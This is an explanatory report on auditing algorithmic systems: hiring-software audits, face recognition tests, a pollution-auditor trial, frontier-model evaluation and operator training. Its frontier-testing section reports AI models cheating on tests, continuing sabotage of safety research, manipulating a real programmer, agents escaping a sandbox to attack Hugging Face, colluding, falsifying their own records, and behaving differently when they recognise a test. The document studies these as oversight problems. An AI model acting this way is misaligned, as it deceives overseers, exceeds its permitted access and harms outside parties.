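WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has since given the department more money and staff, and that Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner early in 2026. Levine has made algorithmic decisions one of several priorities. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use before the department contacts them. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

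No one knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. The Cornell researchers argue that outsiders can't find out from public records, because they can't tell which employers use the software or whether the published audits are typical. The law did change some conduct, as with the employer that dropped automated tools for jobs in the city.

### An audit that looked beyond the overall result

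Even an honest audit can miss discrimination if it compares the wrong numbers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined records from Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. A staff member turns an employer's requirements into search terms, runs the search on a commercial platform called TalentClue, reads the resulting profiles, and sends the employer a shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022.

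Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of the people hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor who compared only those two figures would have found nothing wrong. Galdón-Clavell got different results after splitting the shortlists by type of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
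| Salary under €15,000 | About 9.5% | About 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

For mid-salary jobs, the agency shortlisted about 20 fewer women than men for every 1,000 of each. Women did as well as men for the lowest-paid and part-time jobs, so similar overall totals for men and women could hide women's lower chance of being shortlisted for better jobs.

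These figures don't show that the software discriminated. The gap could have come from TalentClue's ranking, from the staff who chose the search terms and the shortlists, or from differences between the candidates. The records contain no information on qualifications or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare women with similarly qualified men. Sex is missing from 24 percent of the records. One person can also appear in many pairings, which makes the results less certain than a sample of 497,000 suggests. The apparent equality in hiring is also uncertain, because the agency doesn't systematically learn what happens after it sends a shortlist.

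Some of the causes are hidden from the agency itself. TalentClue's owner did not reveal how the platform ranks people, and neither the agency nor the platform kept a record of the profiles a search left out. The data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce. Either the service failed to reach older people, or someone removed them from the data. An auditor who compared only the groups in the data would not have noticed that older people were missing.

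The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also shrank, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting became rarer for everyone over the same years, so the process may not have become fairer. Audits of the same service in 2017 and 2022 could still have reached opposite conclusions.

Galdón-Clavell argues that one-off audits of software are not enough and that organisations should monitor the whole hiring process continuously. The advice may be right, although Galdón-Clavell's company, Eticas, sells audits and would profit from it. Galdón-Clavell goes too far, however, in claiming that an audit of the kind New York requires would have cleared the Barcelona system. New York's audits measure who gets through the step where the employer uses the software, which is closer to shortlisting than to hiring, so such an audit might have found some of the gap. But it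 would not have had to separate the results by salary, which is where the gap was clearest.

### Publicly naming companies

The best-known case of companies improving a product after an outside audit began in 2018. Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. It used 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and named the companies in the published results. The programs made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but many on darker-skinned women.

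In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the three companies named in the first study and on two others. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Named in the first study? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
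| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions that made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. The two unnamed companies did about as badly as the named ones had before. This contrast and the timing both suggest that public criticism contributed to the improvement.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment. The researchers did not choose at random which companies to name, and nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first test, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew what kind of photos the researchers were using, so they could have done well on the second test by adding similar photos to their training data, without improving as much on blurred or badly lit pictures. Amazon objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version, and that guessing someone's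 sex is a different task from recognising who they are.

Amazon's second point also limits the value of the improvement, because a face recognition program can still confuse two women after its maker has fixed a separate program that guesses their sex. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021) reports problems in a third task, detecting whether a picture contains a face. When photos were degraded with effects such as blur, products from Amazon, Microsoft and Google made more errors on people who were older or had darker skin.

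Two of the named companies later withdrew the products. IBM announced in 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that guesses people's sex. The audit had helped start the public argument about whether companies should sell such tools, though it did not lead directly to either decision. Nobody measured whether improving the programs or withdrawing them prevented any harm.

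### NIST's facial recognition tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested facial recognition for much longer. Companies voluntarily submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on its own large photo collections and publishes the results by name. The companies can't see the photos, so this test is harder to prepare for than the one that used parliamentarians' photos.

Face recognition has become much more accurate. In 2014 the best algorithms failed to find the right person in a large database in about 4 percent of searches. NIST put the figure at 0.2 percent in 2018, and by April 2020 the best algorithm had an error rate of 0.08 percent, according to Crumpler (2020) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation. Grother, who works on the tests at NIST, describes "broad durable gains" in slides that trace one American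 company's algorithms from 2017 to 2026. In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest test of searches. It said that its errors in matching visa photos with border photos had fallen by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry.

In 2019 NIST published a study of how the accuracy of face recognition algorithms varied with sex, age, and race or country of birth. The rate of false negatives, where an algorithm fails to match two photos of the same person, usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three. The rate of false positives, where it matches photos of different people, often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Many algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces far more often than white ones, though some of the most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps between groups.

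False positives can do more damage than false negatives. Someone whose phone doesn't recognise her can type a code, but a false match can lead the police to the wrong person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States tied to false matches as of March 2026.

A program's errors can fall for everyone while the gap between groups persists. For example, a hypothetical shop compares 10,000 visitors a day with photos of 100 suspected thieves, which makes a million comparisons. If the program wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, the shop will confront about one innocent person a day. If the error rate is ten times higher for one group, a second shop with the same number of visitors, all from that group, will confront about ten. If the developer then makes the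 program ten times more accurate for everyone, the first shop will confront about one innocent person every ten days and the second about one a day, which is still ten times as many.

NIST now publishes measures of these differences for each algorithm, in a table last updated in March 2025 on its page *FRTE Demographics*. According to the page, false negatives depend strongly on image quality, so better cameras can prevent some of them. Companies have started to compete on fairness. In 2022, IDEMIA claimed that its algorithm was more than twice as fair as those of its 20 most accurate competitors, as Biometric Update reported, and in 2026 it claimed to be in the "top tier" for fairness in false positives. But ranking a company against its rivals doesn't show how large the remaining gap is, or whether it is small enough for a particular use.

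### How much of the improvement did testing cause?

Testing probably caused some of the improvement. Buyers can look up which algorithm makes the fewest errors, so a company that does badly may lose sales. Engineers also learn where their algorithm fails. Before 2019, few buyers had figures to compare, so a company could ignore the difference between groups with fairly little risk.

But facial recognition would have improved without NIST's testing. NIST attributed the gains between 2014 and 2018 to deep convolutional neural networks, which were improving image recognition generally at the time. Companies also had more photos and faster chips. To measure the effect of testing, researchers would need to compare tested companies with similar untested ones, or algorithms whose group differences NIST published with algorithms whose differences it didn't. No such comparison exists, so any estimate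 of the effect is a guess. Testing probably did more to narrow the gaps between groups than to improve overall accuracy, because companies already had a commercial reason to improve accuracy.

Improvements in the laboratory also take time to reach the people affected. Grother's slides warn about the continued use of old algorithms, and a police force that bought its software in 2017 does not benefit from a better version until it upgrades. NIST also does not test a shop's camera, list of suspects or staff. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff confronted innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl whom they searched. NIST had already been publishing accuracy figures for years when federal regulators imposed a five-year ban on the company's use of the technology in its stores. The regulators noted that false positives were more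 common in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may get a flattering report. The strongest evidence on whether this can be fixed comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013).

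Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory picked its auditor and paid the fee, much as employers do in New York. The researchers worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, over two years. The new system had four parts:

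- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a factory could not withhold payment.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, the auditors' reports were mostly false. The auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (tiny particles of soot and dust), but when the researchers took their own measurements, they found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

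Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Emissions from the factories they audited also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other factories, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The trial did not measure whether people living nearby became healthier, though breathing less soot is very likely to be good for them. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its audits.

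The trial tested all four changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most. A government that copied only the central fund might get much less benefit.

### What carries over to AI

New York's employers and California's chatbot companies also choose and pay their auditors, so the incentives are very similar. The Gujarat trial is good evidence that this arrangement can corrupt a whole market, even when the auditors are legally considered independent. Auditors of hiring software may be much more honest, but nobody has rechecked enough of their work to know. The random scores and missing data in New York's published audits suggest that rechecking would be worthwhile.

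Rechecking audits could also take little work. Given the employer's records, a city official could recalculate an impact ratio in minutes, whereas a technician in Gujarat had to climb a chimney with measuring equipment. Confirming that the records are genuine would take longer. Eticas has suggested that regulators rerun a small random share of audits, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

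Several conditions that helped in Gujarat are missing in New York. Gujarat's regulator knew which factories needed an audit, but New York doesn't know which employers use covered software, so it has no complete list for assigning auditors. Gujarat also had a legal limit on emissions, and a factory risked losing its water and electricity if an accurate reading showed it was over the limit. New York's hiring law sets no comparable limit, so better auditors alone might change very little.

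Particulates are also easier to define than fairness. Honest technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two honest auditors in Barcelona could have reached opposite conclusions, depending on whether they compared hires or mid-salary shortlists. Paying the auditors from a central fund would not have settled which comparison to make, so a regulator would have to specify it or let auditors look further than the rules require.

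Random assignment might also work badly where very few auditors have the necessary skills. Any qualified engineer can measure soot, but an auditor who understands hiring software may know nothing about medical imaging. A regulator could assign auditors at random within each speciality if each had enough auditors.

No one seems to have run a comparable trial with AI audits, but New York would be a suitable place for one. The city could let half of the employers that now publish audits keep choosing their own auditors, and randomly assign the rest auditors paid from a common fund. It could then recheck a sample of audits from both groups and see whether employers who received more accurate results changed how they hire.

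## What can outside tests of frontier models establish?

Outside testers can establish that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, can do something dangerous or that it misbehaved in a particular setting, but not that it will behave well everywhere else. Frontier models have no single task, no fixed population of users and no agreed pass mark, whereas an auditor of hiring software knows what the software is for and can measure how it treats applicants.

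The same model might write a bank's refusal letters and search for flaws in the bank's network, so testers can't cover every use. They pick a few abilities that could cause great harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon, and set tasks that require them. Success shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails may either lack it or have needed a better prompt, better tools or more computing time.

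As with lending software, a short test can easily miss a rare fault, and developers can run a model far more often than testers do. If a model does something harmful once in 1,000 runs, testers who run it 100 times will probably miss it, but a developer that runs 20,000 copies should expect to see it about 20 times.

Because these tests have no pass mark, developers have to decide how much doubt to accept. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests changed those releases without proving that the models were dangerous. But developers run much of this testing themselves, so these cases don't show that outside testing led to the safeguards.

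### Who tests, and on what terms

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government organisation founded in 2023. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's agents, and Apollo Research are private evaluators. The US government has a testing body in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

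Evaluators often work in a hurry. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, instead of the weeks they used to get (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). They often have to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and a usage cap keeps them from running large tests in time.

Good tests are also expensive. EquiStamp, a testing company, considered building a harder hacking test based on unpublished software flaws. It would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

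AISI publishes results about named models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, for example, describes that Anthropic model as a step up from earlier ones at hacking. Private evaluators may have to negotiate with the developer over what they publish, and METR cannot stop a release, whatever it finds. The former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

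### What AISI's tests have found

In one set of tests, AISI checked whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and none did so unprompted. AISI also checked whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time, compared with 3 and 4 percent for two earlier Anthropic models, while another, Opus 4.7, never did. A buyer or regulator can use figures like these to compare models, but they don't show how often sabotage would occur in ordinary work.

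Cheating makes other results hard to interpret, because testers who don't notice it will credit a model with a skill it may not have. Every model in one group of AISI's hacking tests tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and the models rarely admitted it. In one case, the testers had made a task impossible by setting it up wrongly, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. AISI says the attempt did no damage, and that its count of cheating is a minimum because its monitoring software may have missed some cases.

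In late July 2026 the institute ran 122 tests of seven models on simulated company networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the tests. Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real programmer. The institute had given the models internet access because a real attacker would have it. A sealed network would have protected the programmer, but the institute would not have seen this behaviour.

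The institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October 1 it was ready to resume most testing, with tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Also in July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI did not know about it for a week. After Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Three days later, OpenAI found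 that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI then invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents had behaved. It planned to give their three researchers two days on its premises. After the researchers pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and increased the number of agent records from about 285 to about 1,300. The records included the agents' written reasoning.

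METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because it might help the group.

The investigators also corrected the explanation of why the agents attacked, finding that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could make their answers look legitimate. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers. OpenAI had first reported that they broke in to steal them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

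If agents are after the answers, a developer can lock the answers away, but that would not have helped here. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs the agents had to attack were impossible to break into in the permitted way, which gave many agents a reason to cheat. Removing impossible tasks might prevent more trouble than guarding the answers more closely.

The investigation has large gaps, partly because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions. These did not include whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. METR could not test this model because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

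The records were also too long for three people to read, so METR had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, analyse most of them. Copies of the same model made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Its analysis contained mistakes and tended to favour the agents, and in one case it left out that an agent had plainly acted deceptively. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators. Some agents had also falsified parts of their own records. METR found this in at least 7 percent of the records it reviewed, though the cases it found were small experiments.

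OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the arrangement. METR stated that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR stood by its findings, but acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong complained that the team was too small and its remit too narrow. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. This reader wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

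The complaint about the terms is fair, but METR's report was independent enough to correct a widely repeated explanation and describe its own weaknesses in detail. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring and the isolation of models under test. Those changes were outside the scope of METR's review, so its report can't show whether they work.

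### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. Bengio and colleagues write that this ability has become more common, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real cases, but recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. If it misbehaves at its usual rate in the rest, testers will see misbehaviour in only 1 percent of their tests. They could correct the figure if they knew how often the model recognised a test and how it behaved when it didn't, but a model doesn't always write down that it suspects a test.

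Tests can also overstate how often a model misbehaves, because they can provoke misconduct that would be rarer in ordinary work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were trying to fool a scoring system, which most ordinary work wouldn't have. Testers can make a test harder to recognise by making it more realistic, for instance by connecting it to the internet, but then a misbehaving model can reach real people.

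### The law in December 2026

The EU's rules on outside evaluation are the strictest of the three discussed here. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test any of their models that could pose the most serious risks. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough and when the company looked for a qualified evaluator but could not find one.

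Since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly concern models on the EU market, so it is less clear whether they cover an internal prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

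California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, to say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It does not require outside tests, so a developer could comply by saying that nobody outside the company had tested the model. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks, though Illinois now also requires annual outside audits.

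SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require developers to report critical safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the laws' definitions generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A developer might therefore not have to report a break-in that injured nobody.

California may change both rules. On September 18, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave a state agency until November 16 to report on whether large frontier developers should have to host independent verifiers in their labs. The agency also had to consider whether to widen the definition of a reportable incident to include cases where a developer loses control of a model.

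The federal government relies on a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on September 29. In early December they agreed that each company would set up an internal safety monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. There is no penalty for missing that date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

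Three proposals before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Who would test models | How the government could intervene | Main weakness or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | It could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
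| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | No advanced model could be released without its approval | Government does not run the tests itself |
| SAFE AI Act (draft by Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release | Most measures would start after 18 months |

The three also differ on when testing would happen. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before it releases one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model can do harm during training or internal testing. The research model behind the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so a pre-release check would have missed it. Even the SAFE AI Act's earlier tests might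 not have prevented the attack, since it happened during a test. Those tests would also have to be run in a secure environment.

None of the current proposals would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would have overridden new state rules on outside audits of frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill.

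### Should outside testing be compulsory?

The main argument for keeping tests voluntary is that nobody yet knows which tests to require. Once a law requires a particular test, developers have a reason to train for it. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that scores of 95 percent across the board could mean companies already train for existing tests. A legal requirement might also make companies more guarded. OpenAI chose to give METR unredacted written reasoning from more than a thousand agents, but a company forced to share might hand over only what the law specified.

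The argument for mandatory access is that voluntary access lets the developer decide who tests its model, for how long and which questions they may ask. A company that allows a thorough investigation also risks embarrassment that a more secretive competitor avoids. OpenAI gave METR more time and data when asked, but METR could not have forced it to.

Some supporters of regulation want a competitive market of verifiers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that rules fixed in law can't keep up with the technology, while verifiers who are accountable for results can. But developers who choose and pay their own verifiers may reward leniency, as factories in Gujarat did. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, because there are only about five frontier labs. It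 also warns that a rule that made release depend on CAISI's tests would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and equipment.

Forcing developers to give outside testers access would solve the problem of access, but it would not make the tests more informative. A regulator could test a model for a month and still not know how it behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. A release licence based on such tests could therefore reassure people more than the evidence justifies, although it would still help to block a model that had clearly shown a dangerous ability.

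The case for compulsion is stronger after a serious incident. Investigators then don't need a pass mark or a prediction, because they are examining something that has already happened. A law could require the developer to preserve its records, let investigators follow the evidence beyond an agreed list of questions, and limit redactions to security risks and genuine trade secrets. METR has called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the worst, or at least review the company's findings. The law would also need to require adequate monitoring, because otherwise a company could avoid an investigation by not looking for incidents. OpenAI took a week to notice this one even without that incentive.

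## What must operators be taught, and does training work?

Training rules generally require operators to learn what the system cannot do reliably, how to interpret and act on its output, and when not to follow it. None of the rules compared here requires operators to pass a test, and several require only that they attend a course. This is a weakness because people can finish a course feeling more skilled but perform no better. Practice with a system's actual mistakes looks more promising, though the evidence comes from small studies.

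In the loan case, bank officers would learn what a score of 52 means and that the program may score self-employed borrowers badly. They would also learn to depart from the score when the file contains something the program got wrong or could not know, such as a stranger's debt or a signed contract for a better job. The Washington State Legislature required training on similar topics in its facial recognition law.

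### The EU's weakened duty on AI literacy

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required developers and deployers to address their staff's "AI literacy". The consolidated text of the Act in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* defines this as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition does not mention noticing when a particular output is wrong.

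Employers originally had to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment that also postponed the high-risk duties, weakened this duty. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), employers only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the regulation's preamble, a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

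*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendment, slightly overstates this change when it describes it as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. The old text already asked employers only to act "to their best extent". The European Commission had also told employers that they did not have to measure what their staff knew, in answers that Spain's AI agency, AESIA, republished. Employers did not have to issue certificates either, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* notes. An employer that ran a course and recorded attendance was probably safe already, and the amendment makes it safer.

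The lighter duty is reasonable for a café that uses a chatbot to write its menus, but much less reassuring for a bank that scores borrowers. The AI Act's stricter rule for high-risk systems requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The amendment did not change what that rule requires, but it does not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. Until then, Article 4 contains the only training duty in the Act that covers the loan officer.

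Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, report no published evidence that any literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 originally asked. They offer three explanations. Most corporate courses teach people to use AI productively, so someone can become fluent at writing prompts without learning how the system fails. Course sellers have no quality standard to meet. Existing tests of AI literacy were mostly built for students and the general public.

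The three researchers want people who oversee high-risk systems to take a documented competence assessment at least once a year and whenever the system changes. They oppose certificates for now, because without a validated test a certificate would make an unproven course look rigorous. Their own proposal also lacks a validated test, so each employer would have to design its own assessment and could make it as easy as it liked.

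### Canada and the US government

Canada's rules for federal departments depend on how much harm a decision could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels, from little or no impact to very high and irreversible impact. Its 2023 version required no training at level one and documentation about the system at level two. At level three, employees had to complete courses. At level four, the courses had to recur, and the department needed a way to verify completion.

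Canada amended the directive on June 24, 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The government's draft of the changes, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that at every level, everyone who develops, uses, manages or makes decisions with a system be trained for their role. At the top two levels, the training would recur and include technical subjects such as machine learning. The draft dropped the requirement to verify that people had completed the training. It added a potentially more useful requirement to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and to use them to find and correct problems. With these records, a department could at least see whether its staff behaved differently after a course.

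White House memorandum M-25-21 directs US federal agencies to ensure that operators of their high-impact AI have enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret and act on its output. Of these rules, it comes closest to requiring a check of operators' skill, but each agency decides what form the assessment takes.

| Rule | Who needs training | What the employer must do | Is there a test of skill? |
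|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Staff and others who use AI on the organisation's behalf | Take measures to support AI literacy | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | People assigned to oversee the system | Choose people with the necessary competence and training | No set test |
| Canada's directive, 2023 version, level four | Employees who review, explain and oversee the system | Provide recurring courses and verify completion | No |
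| Canada's 2024 draft, levels three and four | Everyone who develops, uses, manages or decides with the system | Provide recurring training for each role | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Operators of high-impact AI | Provide training, assessment and oversight | Agencies must assess operators, but there is no common test or pass mark |

### Three effects that are easy to confuse

A training course might teach operators more about AI, make them better at spotting errors, or make them trust the system less whether or not it is right. Employers usually measure only what operators know about AI, if they measure anything. A badly designed test can fail to distinguish better error detection from lower trust.

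Suppose an officer at the bank handles 100 applications, and the program recommends the right decision in 90 of them. Before training, she accepts every recommendation. The table shows how two invented courses might change her work.

| | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 10) | Right recommendations overridden (of 90) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 90 |
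| After a course that helps her spot errors | 5 | 1 | 94 |
| After a course that makes her distrust the program | 5 | 45 | 50 |

An examiner who tested her only on the ten wrong recommendations would give both courses the same mark, even though one makes her much worse at her job. A course on how machine learning works might raise her quiz score without changing her decisions.

### Courses in comparing faces

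Someone who checks a facial recognition match has to decide whether two photos show the same person, and police and security agencies send staff on courses to learn this. In *Do Professional Facial Image Comparison Training Courses Work?* (2019), Towler, Kemp and colleagues reviewed the content of 11 such courses and tested four of them by measuring how accurately 152 novices and 236 specialist trainees matched faces before and after training.

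The one-hour and half-day courses did not improve accuracy, yet 93 percent of trainees believed they had got better. A three-day course, which taught the slow feature-by-feature method that forensic examiners use, improved accuracy slightly, and only on some tests.

The most worrying result is the gap between how skilled trainees believe they are and how well they perform. A trainee who wrongly thinks she has become an expert may defend a false match with more confidence than before. The gap also means that end-of-course feedback forms are almost useless for judging whether the training worked.

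These courses taught people to judge faces, not to work with a machine's suggestions. But an operator who cannot tell two strangers apart will struggle to correct a program that confuses them, no matter how well she understands the program.

### Warnings and practice with failures

A trainer can tell operators that a system makes mistakes or let them experience some. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared the two approaches in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). They taught 24 people to run a simulated life-support system with the help of a program that diagnosed faults. Some trainees only heard that the program could be wrong, while others also saw it make wrong diagnoses during practice. Afterwards, those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked more of the information they needed to verify the program's advice.

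Even with more checking, some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis. With only 24 participants, the study cannot reliably show how much the training reduced such errors. It provides stronger evidence that experiencing failure changes how people work than that it prevents harm.

Explaining automation bias to operators can also reduce some errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues gave some participants in a simulated flight task training specifically about automation bias. These participants followed the system's incorrect instructions less often, but they were no better at noticing problems that the system failed to flag.

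The difference makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives the operator something to check and a missing alert does not. An officer can look up a debt that the bank's program flags, but she will find a forged payslip the program overlooked only if she routinely examines payslips. A course therefore has to teach people when to look without a prompt, as well as how to question the prompts they get.

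### Doctors who received wrong advice

Doctors already have years of training in diagnosis, so they might need only a short course on AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

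Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Twenty hours of training clearly did not prevent this drop, but the trial can't show whether it made the drop smaller, because every doctor had taken the course.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 percent of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20 percent correctly and the most experienced 46 percent.

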